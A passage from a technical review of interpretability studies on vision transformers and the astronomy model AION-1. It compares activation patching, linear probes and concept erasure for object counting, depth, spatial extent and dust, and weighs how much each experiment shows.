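Zhang and colleagues tested individual blocks of AION-1 by restoring and corrupting their contributions. Giving each galaxy the image of another lowered the R² of the redshift predictions from 0.931 to −0.127. Restoring only the first block's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931, and corrupting only that contribution lowered it to −0.11. No other block had effects this large in both tests.

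They also used patching to check their finding about Head 1, the head that gives the best probe for spatial extent. They paired compact galaxies with extended ones at nearly the same redshift and swapped Head 1's output within each pair. If the prediction depended on that output, it should have moved towards the partner's prediction. The prediction moved by less than 1% of the difference between the two. This is better evidence than zeroing the head, because the swap uses values that the head produces on real galaxies.

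### The counting transformer

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. They started from ViT-B/32, a standard twelve-layer model, and trained it on synthetic images containing one to ten black shapes. Each shape was a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. The trained model counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

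In the main example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and a second image was the same but without the rectangle. The researchers swapped activations between the two runs in both directions, one layer at a time. Each swap covered the tokens at the rectangle's position, the token at the square's position, or the CLS token, which the model uses for its final answer. They also trained probes to read the total count from a single token.

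| Tokens | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's position | Early | Poorly | Yes |
| Square's position | Middle | Poorly, but improving | Yes |
| Object positions | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes, over 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, moving the square's token from the two-object run to the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, although the square was the same in both images. The token must have contained some information about the other object, even though a probe could not decode the exact count from it.

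Part of this mismatch may come from the tests themselves. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while the swap only had to change the answer from one to two. A token with rough information about the number of objects could therefore change the answer in the swap without letting the probe identify the exact count. Results from images with more objects fit this explanation. When an image had three objects and the corrupted version had only the rectangle, swapping in the rectangle's tokens raised the count from one to two in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to three. The probes also had only 750 training images for 768 inputs, so they may have missed a signal.

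In the final layers, a probe could read the count from object tokens that no longer affected the answer. Object tokens cannot affect the answer after the last block, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. But in the examples with three or four objects, they had already lost their influence by the eleventh layer, even though the attention heads in the twelfth could still have read them. This is better evidence that the model had stopped using the information.

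Swapping the CLS token in the middle layers had no effect even though it contained the count. However, the object tokens still held the original count, and later attention heads could have written it back into the CLS token. Huang and Chang suggest something similar. The failed swap therefore shows only that the CLS token did not determine the answer at that stage, and the model could still have used it. Swapping the CLS token and the object tokens together would help test whether it did.

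The experiment is good evidence that information can be present in a vision network without being used, and used without being detectably present. But the evidence is narrow, because Huang and Chang used one checkpoint of one model, their patching results come from 20 pairs of images, and every shape lined up exactly with the patches. They also did not delete a circuit or train probes on a damaged network.

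Larger models show part of the same pattern. *Getting to the Point* (2026) studied models that combine an image encoder with a language model and had been further trained to count objects. The researchers replaced all the image tokens at one layer with those from an image containing a different number of objects. The image tokens controlled the count in the earlier layers, and then their influence faded. The layer where it faded depended on the model and how it had learned to count.

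Sanghavi also used patching to ask whether a vision transformer carries depth information forward or derives it again. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different depths and, within each pair, swapped only the part of each activation that lay along the depth probe's weight vector. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the probe remained one layer later and 18% four layers later. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly derives depth again.

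That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A probe's weight vector usually captures only part of a concept's effect on a layer, so the swap may have left most of the depth signal in place. A later probe with different weights could read the unswapped part, even if the layers in between only carried it forward. Erasing depth from the whole layer and training new probes downstream would be a more direct test. The experiment also measured depth predictions, not the model's classifications, so it does not show whether the model uses depth.

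### Steps that vision researchers have run

No published vision study appears to run the full sequence on one circuit and one concept. Researchers have run most of the steps separately:

| Step | Closest vision experiment | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete components and train a new probe | Hackett and colleagues, depth in a robot model | The robot's behaviour |
| Probe every later layer after an edit | Zhang and colleagues, spatial extent in AION-1 | Erasure after deleting a head |
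| Train a nonlinear probe after linear erasure | He and colleagues, attributes of faces | Later layers and behaviour |
| Hold later components at intact values | Gandelsman and colleagues, hidden units in CLIP | A refitted probe |
| Erase a concept and run the original readout | Zhang and colleagues, dust in Head 3 | Dust information outside that head |

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) ran another partial version of the test. It found the positions where probes could best read the contents of a diagram, replaced the activations there with their average, and measured how well the model answered questions, using randomly chosen positions as a control. This tests whether the model depends on those positions, but not whether a refitted probe could still read the diagram elsewhere.

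The AION-1 study comes closest to the full design, and its layer-by-layer results show why one later probe is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent from the first block's output, the loss in R² for redshift was 0.105 at that point, 0.006 after the next attention step, and 0.054 by the end of the encoder. A single probe after the attention step would have suggested almost complete recovery. The loss grew again because later layers, which normally make redshift easier to decode, did so less after the erasure.

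The study also does not establish how spatial extent became readable again. The eraser removed the linear signal from the average over all tokens, but not necessarily from each token. Attention gives some tokens more weight than others, so the next layer could have recovered a linear signal that had cancelled out in the average. This would not require a nonlinear code such as the product of p and q. Probes on individual tokens at the cut could test this explanation.

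Zhang and colleagues did measure behaviour after erasing information from Head 3's output. Removing the linear dust signal lowered the accuracy of redshift predictions for the dustiest galaxies no more than the shuffled-label control did. Removing information about how the image changes the redshift prediction lowered the R² by 0.019 more than its control did. The model therefore uses something in Head 3's output, but apparently not the dust information that a linear probe can read there.

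They did not run this last test on spatial extent. It would involve zeroing Head 1, erasing spatial extent from the outputs of the other eleven heads, and running the original redshift readout. If the predictions became clearly worse than with a shuffled-label eraser, the copies of spatial extent in the other heads would probably explain why the model did not need Head 1.
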